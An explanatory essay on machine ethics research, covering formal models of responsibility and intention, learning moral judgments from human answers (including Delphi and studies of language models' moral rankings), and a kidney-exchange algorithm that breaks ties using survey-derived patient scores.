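On the slide with the runaway train, Conitzer and colleagues put a second pair of labels, "save own patient" and "save someone else's patient", under the same tree. The passive label doesn't distinguish these options, because the doctor actively treats somebody either way, but many people think she owes more to her own patient. Conitzer and colleagues raise roles and relationships as questions on the slide, but the framework paper doesn't propose a way to represent them.

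Relationships affect people's judgments even in the train case. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes experiments with one person on the main track and one on the side track. People found it more permissible to divert the train when the person on the main track was the decision-maker's brother than when he was a stranger.

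A game tree can include a relationship such as "player 1 is player 3's doctor", but the program also needs information about what the relationship requires, which varies with the situation. A family doctor should normally put her own patients first, but a doctor sharing out scarce intensive-care beds should not. A parent may favour her child at home but not when marking exams. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing harm in groups of AI agents, uses duties in a similar way to decide when a failure to act counts as a cause. Somebody has to supply the duties, which come from particular professions and institutions.

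A defender of the framework can reply that expected utility also needs new values for each problem, and few people would call it ad hoc for that reason. This is a good defence of the passive label in cases like the runaway train, where the physical facts determine where the label goes. It is much weaker in the cases of the ventilator, the convicted man and the doctor's own patient, where the designer has to answer most of the moral question before she can fill in the tree. In those cases, the repairs largely bring back the case-by-case rules that the team wanted to avoid.

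### Later definitions of responsibility and intention

The Duke team does not seem to have published a solution concept that uses the passive label. Another group, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, defined active and passive responsibility without any label in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024). Under their definitions, an agent is actively responsible for a result if its choice forces that result whatever happens around it, and passively responsible if it could have prevented the result, given what happened around it. In their example, a robot that leaves a plant unwatered on a day without rain is passively responsible for the plant's death, because it could have watered the plant, but not actively responsible, because rain might have saved it.

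But only player 1 can save player 2 from the runaway train. If she leaves it alone, she forces his death, so on this definition she is actively responsible for it, just as she would be for player 3's death if she switched. Because the tree is symmetric, any definition that uses only choices and results must treat the two deaths alike.

Such definitions can still capture differences that the label misses. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two cars that meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Both would get the same passive label, but the first car would have had a 0.8 chance of stopping if it had braked, and the second only 0.4. The first car's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. Mu and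 Najib average the two increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64. The same method gives the second car 0.24. They say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, though they hope their method can contribute to it.

Intention is closer to what the Duke team wanted, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it in a way that a program could apply. A person acted in order to bring about an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for her had that outcome been going to happen anyway. The definition also requires that no smaller part of the outcome would pass the same test, which excludes side effects.

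In the usual trolley case, a person can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people on the main track to one man on the side track. If each death counts as −100 and the effort of pulling the lever as −1, pulling it scores −101 and leaving it scores −500. If the five were going to survive anyway, leaving the lever would score 0 and she would have no reason to pull it, so she intends to save them. If the one man were going to die anyway, she would still pull it, because leaving it would score −600, so she doesn't intend his death.

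In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track, and the train stops short of the five only because it hits the man. Suppose that, in the model, his death is what stops the train. If he were going to die anyway, the train would stop without her help, and leaving the lever alone would score −100, which is better than the −101 for pulling it. So she intends his death as a means of saving the others. Pulling the lever is active in both the original case and the loop, and the same people live and die, so the passive label can't distinguish the cases. But people typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop, and the definition of intention gives a possible reason.

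The answer depends on how the modeller describes the loop. If she represents the collision and the death separately, the collision stops the train. The man's death alone would not save the five, so the person at the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. Their definition also compares an action with a set of alternatives, often just a "default action" such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects. For example, a man who takes one of two equally paid jobs intends to earn the money if we compare his choice with not working, but not if we compare it with taking the other job. So a designer who uses the definition still has to make the kind of choice that the passive label required.

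In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2019) define a person as facing a dilemma between several statements if every action open to her forces at least one of them to be true, and this would no longer hold if any statement were removed. Someone who must kill either Alice or Bob faces a dilemma. She doesn't face one if she can also leave it to chance which of them dies, because she can then avoid choosing. Naumov and Yew show that blame doesn't capture this difference. If a person is to blame for whatever she could have prevented, she is to blame in both situations for the death of whichever one dies.

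On this definition, player 1 faces a dilemma between player 2's death and player 3's death. The definition might help a machine recognise when to hand a decision to a person, but it doesn't show which death to choose. To represent a moral ban, Naumov and Yew give the forbidden action an infinite cost, which removes it from the options. They mention that a Kantian might rule out pulling the lever in this way. Somebody still has to decide which actions get the infinite cost.

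### Do disarmament games belong to the moral programme?

Yuan Deng and Conitzer published new game theory during the grant. Their paper *Disarmament Games* (2017) studies games in which two players take turns giving up some of their options before they play. The main example extends the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, but defecting always gives a player more, so both defect and get 1. Each player also has a "painful" option, which yields 0.5 against a defector, while cooperating yields 0.

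Player 1 first gives up the option to defect. If play started now, player 2 would defect, player 1 would choose the painful option, and each would get 0.5. So player 2 does better by giving up the option to defect too. Cooperating is then the best choice for both, and each gets 3. Neither player gains by abandoning the process at any stage.

Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether players can reach a given outcome in this way is NP-complete, even with only three rounds of disarmament, so no known method is fast for all large games. Their other main result is more encouraging, and concerns players who can limit how often they use an option without giving it up entirely. If a pair of payoffs is possible in the game and gives each player more than he could guarantee himself, the players can reach an equilibrium in which both do at least that well. This may take infinitely many steps, but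 they can get close in a reasonable number of rounds.

The paper's players care only about their own payoffs, and it has no account of betrayal, desert or duty. The Future of Life Institute, the US Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation and the Guggenheim Foundation supported the work. In the follow-up, *Disarmament Games With Resource* (2018), players can give up resources, such as weapons, instead of strategies. It is also about reaching good outcomes through commitment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) returns to disarmament, treating it as a kind of promise that others can check after the game.

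Disarmament games could still make machines safer. A program doesn't need to understand why betrayal is wrong if it can reliably give up the option to betray its partner and the partner can see that it has done so. Such a commitment wouldn't help Player 1 at the switch, because neither person on the tracks is threatening her and she has to choose which of them to let the train hit. Research on disarmament games shares funding and two researchers with the moral project, but it doesn't supply any of the moral distinctions missing from the game tree.

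## Can a program learn right and wrong from people's answers?

The Duke team's other approach uses a table of cases that people have judged instead of a game tree. Conitzer and colleagues propose that researchers choose a set of moral dilemmas, describe each one by its morally relevant features, and ask people which actions are right. The researchers then train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to predict the answers from the features. They usually test the classifier on dilemmas left out of its training and count how often its answers match people's.

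### Where the features come from

In a narrow field, many of the features are fairly obvious. For a kidney transplant, they include how likely the patient's body is to reject the organ and how urgently she needs it. Even there, some are open to dispute. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it matters that one patient has made a large donation to medical research and another has not.

The Duke researchers suggest looking to philosophy and psychology for morally relevant features that apply in every field. The philosopher Bernard Gert published a list of such features in 2004, which they call very inclusive. In the same year, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five "moral foundations": harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty, authority, and purity. Later researchers added foundations and divided some of the original ones.

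The foundations are too broad to settle many cases. Slapping a colleague and killing a patient for his organs both count as harm, so a classifier would also need information about the harm's severity and purpose. Somebody has to fill in these details for every case, and this can itself take moral judgment. For example, if you skip a lunch you promised to have with a friend who secretly hoped to cancel, it isn't obvious whether "breaks a promise" should be marked yes.

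### A small example

Suppose ten people say whether each of five acts is wrong and rate each one from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). All the numbers here are invented.

| Act | Breaks a promise | Injures someone | Prevents a serious injury | People who call it wrong | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a promised lunch to watch television | yes | no | no | 9 of 10 | 2.3 |
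| Misses a promised lunch to drive a hurt stranger to hospital | yes | no | yes | 1 of 10 | 1.1 |
| Knocks a stranger over to get on a bus first | no | yes | no | 10 of 10 | 4.2 |
| Knocks a stranger over to get him out of a car's path | no | yes | yes | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Watches television on a free evening | no | no | no | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |

If we label each act with the majority's answer, only missing lunch to watch television and knocking someone over to catch a bus are labelled "wrong". A learning program could fit these labels with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the act prevents a serious injury. If it does, the act is "not wrong". If it doesn't, the next question is whether the act breaks a promise or injures someone. If it does either, the act is "wrong".

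We test the tree on two new acts. A cyclist who is late for work knocks down a pedestrian. He injures someone and prevents no injuries, so the tree gives "wrong", and people would agree. A doctor kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. She injures someone and prevents serious injuries, so the tree gives "not wrong", which most people would reject.

In this table, the doctor has the same features as the person who pushes a stranger out of a car's path, so a program that uses only these features must give both the same verdict, even with more answers about the same five acts. The runaway train posed the same problem for game trees. Here the researchers can add a column for "harms one person to help another" and collect more judgments, but they first have to notice that the column is missing.

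The labels can be yes-or-no answers or ratings of how wrong an act is. Nearly everyone in the example thinks it is wrong to miss lunch for television and to knock someone over to catch a bus, so a program with yes-or-no labels treats the two acts alike. But people think the second is much worse, with an average rating of 4.2 compared with 2.3 for the first. A program can learn to predict such ratings by regression, which fits a formula to the numbers. The ratings are useful when every option is somewhat wrong and the machine has to pick the least bad.

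Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that a program could estimate how probable it is that an action is wrong. From people's labels in the table, though, a program could learn that there is a 90 per cent chance that a person will call the missed lunch wrong. To turn this into a 90 per cent chance that it *is* wrong, we would have to assume something about how reliable people are as moral judges.

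### Readable models, and help from game theory

The team wanted an interpretable model, one whose workings a person can follow. Conitzer and colleagues argue that many people think ethics involves being able to explain why an action is right, as well as doing it. The example suggests a more practical reason, which is that anyone who reads the decision tree can see that it accepts any action that prevents a serious injury, and can guess that this rule will lead to mistakes before a doctor relies on it. A neural network could have the same flaw hidden among millions of numbers.

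Conitzer and colleagues also thought that game theory and machine learning could help each other. Researchers could apply a moral solution concept to a dilemma and enter its verdict, "right" or "wrong", as one more feature. In the parking game, stealing the spot from someone who moved aside is wrong under the 2008 concept by Letchford and colleagues. If people's labels mostly matched the concept's verdicts, the program would learn to give that feature a lot of weight. If people excused the driver with the dying passenger, the program would need another feature to predict this, and the researchers would see what the concept had left out.

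This division of labour is sensible because a solution concept can be used to calculate what each player gave up, which is hard to enter in a table by hand. But it helps only with dilemmas that someone can represent as a game.

### The experiment of 2016

Kumar's 2016 progress note also describes a test of machine learning on moral judgments. The data came from the moral foundations vignettes, a set of short moral scenes that Sinnott-Armstrong and three colleagues published in 2015. In one scene, which appears in the slides by Conitzer and colleagues, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk. People rate how wrong this is on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". The team's best program predicted the rating correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

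Random guessing is a weak baseline. If 35 per cent of the ratings were "very wrong", a program that always answered "very wrong" would score 35 per cent without learning anything about morality. A better rule would predict, for each vignette, the most common rating from other people. If half of the people typically agreed on a rating, this rule would score about 50 per cent, and the team's program would have added only five points. The note reports neither figure. It also gives only the rate of exact matches, so we can't tell whether the program's mistakes were mostly small, such as a 4 instead of a 5, or large.

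A bigger problem with treating the result as a step towards a moral machine is that one of the team's methods can predict ratings without any information about what happens in the vignettes. The team used methods from recommender systems, which shops and streaming services use to guess what a customer will like. One of these, collaborative filtering, predicts a person's rating from other people's ratings. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed on nearly every vignette so far, and Ben gave the stapler vignette a 4. The program predicts that Ann will give it a 4 too. It can do this without any data showing that the vignette involves a stapler, or that throwing one could hurt somebody.

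But this method can't predict ratings for a vignette that nobody has rated. So the experiment shows that a program can fill in some missing ratings in a table of people and cases, which might be useful for predicting how one person's views differ from another's, but not that it can judge a new case. To test that, the researchers would have to withhold every rating of some vignettes and predict those ratings from the vignettes' content alone.

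The team's algorithms generated their own features to make predictions, and interpreting these features might have bridged the gap. The researchers hoped to find new principles behind people's judgments this way. If one feature were high for every scene of disobedience, for instance, they could call it "defies authority" and then score new scenes on it by hand. They were still interpreting the features at the time of the note.

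The 55 per cent result seems never to have appeared in a research paper. The framework paper doesn't mention it, and the progress note lists no other research paper from the project. There may be an unpublished manuscript. The team's published work on learning from judgments is about kidney exchange.

Others have used features that people define in advance. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, ran a study in the United States that scored a large set of scenarios on 15 moral dimensions and fitted a separate linear regression for each participant. Because the regression uses these dimensions and not other people's ratings, it can predict a participant's view of a new scenario once someone has scored it. This approach is closer to the method in the framework paper than the Duke team's experiment was.

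### Can a program be better than the people it learns from?

Some critics think a machine trained on human judgments can at best match human morality. Conitzer and colleagues attribute this worry to Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi, who raised it in 2014, and give two replies.

One reply is that combining many people's views may produce better moral judgments than any single person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. The program's answers may even differ from some of its training labels. If 49 people call a broken promise wrong and one person calls a nearly identical one fine, a simple rule fitted to all 50 answers will classify that one as wrong too.

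The mathematics supports this reply if most people are right and their mistakes are independent. If there is a correct answer and each of 11 people has a 70 per cent chance of finding it, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 25 per cent of the time, less often than a typical member. The method also treats a label that differs from the rest as a mistake, when it may come from the one person who has recognised the prejudice.

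Conitzer saw a risk of "getting stuck at whatever our current level of moral development is". Kumar quotes him as saying that the same tests a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and that people a hundred years from now may condemn how we treat animals.

The other reply is that machine learning may discover general principles that people follow without knowing it, which they could then use to improve their moral intuitions. This is plausible, since speakers of a language also follow rules of grammar that they can't state. But a principle that explains our judgments may explain our bad judgments too. If a program found that people blame a careless driver more when he has a foreign name, that would be a real discovery about moral judgment, but most people would try to stop judging drivers that way.

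So the program's discovery could lead to moral progress, but people would make the decision to reject the pattern. The critics may still be right about a program that simply outputs the predicted judgment. Their objection is weaker against a program that people use to examine their own views, which was one of the project's original aims. Conitzer and colleagues add that even a program with human-level moral judgment would be a great achievement, given how little existed in 2017.

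### Delphi and ordinary language

The framework paper's method depended on turning dilemmas into features, partly because, according to the paper, verbal descriptions "will not suffice for our purposes" given the state of language processing. This was reasonable at the time but soon went out of date. By 2020, researchers were testing language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, on written moral scenarios. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, the ETHICS benchmark, on which models showed some promise in predicting people's responses.

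In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral judgment. The preprint was *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later published a fuller account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They built Delphi by taking UNICORN, a language model already trained on common-sense questions, and training it further on 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations from four existing datasets. Most of the judgments came from educated, white American crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online.

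Nobody had to list the features of each act for Delphi. Its answer to "killing a bear" is "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changes the answer to "it's okay", while adding "to please a child" instead leaves it at "it's wrong". A table of features could give the same answers only if its designer had included a column for each reason.

Delphi matched people's answers on 92.8 per cent of the judgments that Jiang and colleagues had kept out of its training data. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model, matched 79.5 per cent. This was a proper test on new cases, unlike the 2016 experiment. The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair, because Delphi had been trained on the same kinds of question and GPT-4 had not. The older model GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers added some examples to its prompt, so GPT-4 would probably have improved with examples too.

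Delphi also reached 86.9 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of the training examples. It must therefore have learned much of what it needed for this test from its earlier training on text, and the large collection of moral judgments added a few points. The Duke team had expected a program to learn nearly everything from the labelled cases.

Delphi's failures soon became famous. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the institute added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues later measured one kind of bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3 per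 cent of cases overall, and in 6.1 per cent of those about economic groups such as poor, homeless or rich people.

When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have read some of the original sentences as claims about how the world is, so some of these errors may not have been moral ones. But its answers also reflected where its training data came from. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive.

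*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises a different objection, that Delphi turns predictions into moral instructions. Jiang and colleagues designed Delphi to predict what people would say, but it outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of our American respondents would call this wrong". The same objection applies to the Duke method, since a classifier trained to predict labels also returns "right" or "wrong". Changing the wording would help, but a machine that acts on its predictions still uses them as instructions.

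By 2025 Delphi's makers had themselves moved away from relying on examples alone. They compare their original method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments and look for the pattern behind them. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also be used to correct the judgments. Jiang and colleagues likewise combined Delphi with ten moral rules based on Gert's work, such as a rule against killing.

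The hybrid splits a description like "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts, gets a judgment on each part from Delphi or from a rule, and marks which judgments contradict each other. It then drops the judgments that fit worst with the rest and derives a verdict from what remains. A person can see which parts decided the case. Researchers working with ordinary language had thus returned to the explicit moral features and readable chain of reasons that the Duke team wanted.

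### Do language models now judge as people do?

General-purpose language models have since come close to people's average judgments without Delphi's special training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology experiments. The correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. In another study, people judged GPT-4o's moral reasoning to be slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of both a representative sample of Americans and an expert ethicist.

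The judges in the GPT-4o study were people, so the result shows that they preferred GPT-4o's reasoning, perhaps because it was clearer or more polite. It doesn't show that the program has exceeded the human ceiling. A high correlation is also weak evidence if the scenarios range from littering to murder, because a program can get the overall order right while misjudging most of the close cases, where someone might want advice.

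Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and models judged someone who either disclosed information or stayed silent. When both groups judged first-hand, the models' average ratings of the person's character across four disclosure conditions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But the models rated the person's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. People thought competitive motives were more likely when the person disclosed information, while the models' ratings showed little or no consistent change.

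The Duke team had listed motives among the things a moral machine should consider. A model that rates people's motives too favorably could still give the usual verdict on someone who reports a problem, since most people approve of that anyway. It would be more likely to be wrong when the verdict depends on the motive, as when an employee reports a rival to get his job.

Agreement is sometimes lower even on the verdict. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compared the combined preferences of ten language models with the choices of 25 people, who read descriptions of what two people had done and chose which person was morally better. In half of the pairs, one person had done something very good and something mildly bad, and the other had done two mildly good things. For these pairs, people's agreement with the models was not reliably different from 50 per cent, the rate expected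 by chance. With so few participants and only five pairs of this kind, the study can't show how common such disagreement is.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) also used the vignettes from the Duke team's 2016 experiment, to test whether language models have stable moral priorities. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, they gave five models pairs of vignettes and asked which was morally worse. Each vignette described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, which makes 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and showed every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

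They then checked whether each set fitted a single ranking. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, it should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. Otherwise its choices form a circle, which no ranking can explain. When the researchers required each preference to have a probability of at least 50 per cent, only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking. When they required at least 90 per cent, only 8 did, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

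Swapping which vignette came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case Grok, xAI's model, ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and second from the bottom in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share a ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had also put these two at the top and bottom. Averaging had produced a humanlike ranking that the models didn't follow in the individual sets.

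This is a serious warning about the high correlations, many of which also depend on averages, but it doesn't settle how well current models can judge. Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning before answering because they needed the probability of the answer's first word. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more consistent. They also note that people's moral judgments can change with the order of the cases.

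A program that predicts a wrongness rating from a list of features would automatically pass the ranking test. It gives each act a number, so its rankings can't be circular, and the order in which the acts are presented isn't one of its inputs. This is an advantage of the method the Duke team proposed in 2017, but it guarantees only that the program's judgments are consistent. If the order of the questions influenced the people who supplied the ratings, the program would learn that influence too.

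## How were people's judgments built into a kidney exchange?

In the kidney study, the Duke team developed its learning method into a working algorithm. Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary patients, turned the choices into scores, and gave the scores to a program that arranges kidney swaps. When different sets of swaps would treat the same number of patients, the program gives priority to patients with higher scores. The team tested the program on simulated patients and calls the work a proof of concept.

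### The exchange as a graph

Suppose a woman with blood type A wants to give a kidney to her brother, who has type B. In another city, a man with type B wants to give one to his wife, who has type A. Each donor's blood type is wrong for their own patient but right for the other patient, so the two pairs can swap. Both patients then get a kidney from a living donor and leave the waiting list. Freedman notes in her thesis that a kidney from a living donor typically leads to a better outcome than one from a donor who has died.

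In the standard model, each patient-donor pair is a point in a graph. An arrow runs from pair *u* to pair *v* if *u*'s donor can give to *v*'s patient. A swap is a cycle, a route along the arrows that ends where it began. All the operations in a cycle must happen at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs.

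Exchanges also use chains. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who has no patient of her own and gives a kidney to a stranger. The donor who came with that stranger then gives to another patient, and so on. Researchers pair the altruist with a dummy patient, who can accept any donor but doesn't need a kidney, so that they can treat chains like cycles.

The program has to choose cycles and chains that don't overlap, since nobody can give two kidneys. For each permitted cycle or chain *c*, it sets *x(c)* to 1 if it uses *c* and to 0 if it doesn't. If *w(c)* is the value of the transplants in *c*, the program must

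maximise Σ *w(c)* × *x(c)*

so that, for every pair *v*, the *x(c)* of the cycles and chains containing *v* add up to at most 1. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. If every transplant has a value of 1, the answer is the largest possible set of transplants. The problem is NP-hard once cycles can include three pairs, but specially built solvers can handle large real exchanges.

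A kidney exchange may have several ways to reach the maximum number of transplants. Suppose two pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor, and only one pair has a type A patient and a type B donor. That pair can swap with either of the others, but one type B patient will not get a kidney. If all transplants count equally, the choice between the two type B patients depends on details of the solver.

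Most real exchanges already give some transplants more weight than others. Freedman and colleagues say that these weights are often opaque and that committees set them ad hoc. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit that runs an American exchange, considers which hospital registered a pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ, among other things. The weights therefore already reflect somebody's values, and the Duke team was looking for a more principled way to choose those values.

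### What should count?

The team began by asking 100 people which facts about patients a kidney policy should consider. It recruited them for $0.85 each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined that a country was writing a new policy for it. Each person then named four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

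Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They dropped attributes that the UNOS program already used, such as medical compatibility, and categories that at least as many people rejected as accepted. Most participants thought race should not count, for example. Eight categories remained:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Behavioural health, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
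| General health, such as cancer prognosis | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept only the three most-mentioned features because mentions fell from 44 for the third to 18 for the fourth. But the number of mentions partly measures how easily an idea comes to mind. Of the 23 answers about dependents, 78 per cent favoured counting them, compared with 83 per cent of those about general health. Freedman and colleagues accept that perhaps 30 people would have wanted criminal record to count if the survey had asked about it directly.

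The survey also gave age as an example of an attribute, which probably led more people to name it. The researchers included an example to steer people towards specific facts about individuals. They chose age because it had been a common answer in informal trials and existing kidney policy already used it to some extent, so they hoped the effect would be small.

A better procedure would have been to ask a new group about each category that anyone suggested. This would have been worth the trouble, because a category that is dropped at this stage can't affect any later decision. The finished program treats a patient with three small children the same as a patient with none, although most of the people who mentioned dependents thought they should count.

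### Eight patients and 28 choices

For the main survey, the researchers gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission, and before diagnosis had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs.

A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers each judged all 28 pairs in random order, which produced 8,092 choices. For each pair, they imagined having a single kidney to allocate and chose which patient should get it. Half the workers saw the patients' positions on the screen reversed, so that a habit of picking the upper patient would not favour either one.

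A poster by Freedman and colleagues shows one of the harder questions. Patient A is 70, has one drink a month and has no other major health problems. Patient B is 30, has five drinks a day and has skin cancer in remission. Anyone who cares only about age will choose B, but A is better on the other two attributes.

### From choices to scores

To combine the answers, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. Every player *i* has a score *pᵢ*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

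P(*i* beats *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

If one patient has a score of 1 and another has 0.25, the model predicts that 80 per cent of people will choose the first. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers can set one score to 1 and estimate the rest.

The researchers look for the scores that would make the observed choices most probable. In the simplest case, from the 2018 version by Freedman and colleagues, two people each compare the same two patients and choose differently. The probability of this is *p₁p₂* / (*p₁* + *p₂*)², which is highest when the two scores are equal.

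The 2020 version gives an example in which 100 people compare each pair of three patients. Of these, 63 choose patient *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. With *a*'s score set to 1.00, the best estimates are 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. These scores predict that 64 per cent of people will choose *a* over *b*, 71 per cent *a* over *c*, and 59 per cent *b* over *c*.

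The predictions are slightly off because the model can't fit the three results independently. In the data, the odds of choosing *a* over *b* are 63 to 37, or 1.70, and those of choosing *b* over *c* are 58 to 42, or 1.38. In the model, the odds of choosing *a* over *c* must be the product of these, about 2.35, which corresponds to 70 per cent. The actual figure is 72 per cent, so the estimates spread the difference over all three comparisons.

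The researchers estimated the eight patients' scores in two ways. The "direct" method gives each patient a separate score, while the "attribute-based" method builds the scores from the effects of age, drinking and health. The table shows how often people chose each patient, along with both sets of scores, rounded to three decimal places. The last column contains a correction explained below.

| Patient | Chosen | Direct score | Attribute-based, as printed | Attribute-based, reordered |
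|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 30, rare drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3: 30, rare drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 2: 30, frequent drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 5: 70, rare drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 4: 30, frequent drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 7: 70, rare drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
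| 6: 70, frequent drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 8: 70, frequent drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

According to the direct scores, about 66 per cent of people would choose the 70-year-old in the question on the poster. But about 60 per cent would choose a young frequent drinker over an old rare drinker if both were otherwise healthy. So age counted for more than drinking, but drinking and cancer together could outweigh age.

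These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much they value each patient, and people can be almost unanimous about a tiny difference. Suppose 99 out of 100 people would choose a 30-year-old over a 31-year-old who was the same in every other way. The 31-year-old would get a score of about 0.01, although hardly anyone thinks his life matters only a hundredth as much. Freedman and colleagues similarly note that although patient 1's score is more than four times patient 3's, it doesn't follow that saving patient 1 is more than four times as important.

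### An error in the published scores

The attribute-based column appears to be in the wrong order. This version of the model adds the effects of the attributes to the logarithm of the score, so each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed amount. Patient 4 is a frequent drinker with cancer, so his score should be the product of the scores for frequent drinking alone and cancer alone, which is 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038. The table gives him 0.089 and gives the 0.038 to patient 5, who is old but has neither problem.

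Swapping the scores of patients 4 and 5 would make all the products correct, but it is more likely that three pairs of scores need swapping: those of patients 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. The column would then match the order of people's choices. The printed scores would also make sense if they were listed in order from patient 1 to patient 8 while the rows were sorted by popularity. The 2018 version has the same numbers in the same places, and neither version mentions an error, so this correction is based only on the arithmetic.

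In the reordered column, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, frequent drinking by 0.132, and cancer by 0.291. In the printed column, cancer would lower the score more than frequent drinking, which contradicts the survey and the researchers' reading of it. The mistake didn't affect their simulations, because these used the direct scores.

### Using the scores only to break ties

The adapted program solves two integer programs. It starts by finding the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*, and ignores everything about the patients except medical compatibility. It then searches again for the set of transplants with the highest total score:

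maximise Σ (total score of the patients in *c*) × *x(c)*

The rule against overlaps still applies, and a new condition requires the solution to include at least *Q* patients. Suppose the two type B patients in the earlier example are patients 1 and 5 in the table. The type A patient gets a kidney either way, so the program compares 1.000 with 0.070 and chooses patient 1.

The new condition prevents the scores from reducing the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues describe a pool where the program can arrange either a cycle of three pairs or a swap between two, and one pair belongs to both. Suppose the other patient in the swap has the top score, 1.000, and the other two patients in the cycle have the bottom score, 0.003 each. A program that maximized the total score would choose the swap and leave two people untreated to save one. The adapted program must choose the cycle because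 it provides three transplants instead of two.

The researchers restricted the scores in this way because no participant had compared different numbers of patients, such as two people like patient 1 with three like patient 2. This was the right decision, because a score of 0.003 means that people almost always chose someone else when there was one kidney, not that they judged one patient 1 to be worth 300 patient 8s.

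### What changed in the simulations?

The team built a simulated exchange and ran it for five simulated years at a time. Each day, some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the program chose a set of matches. Real matches often fail because a surgeon rejects the organ or a late test shows that it won't suit the patient, so each simulated match went ahead with a probability of 0.5. The simulated population resembled the UNOS pool where possible and the general American population otherwise.

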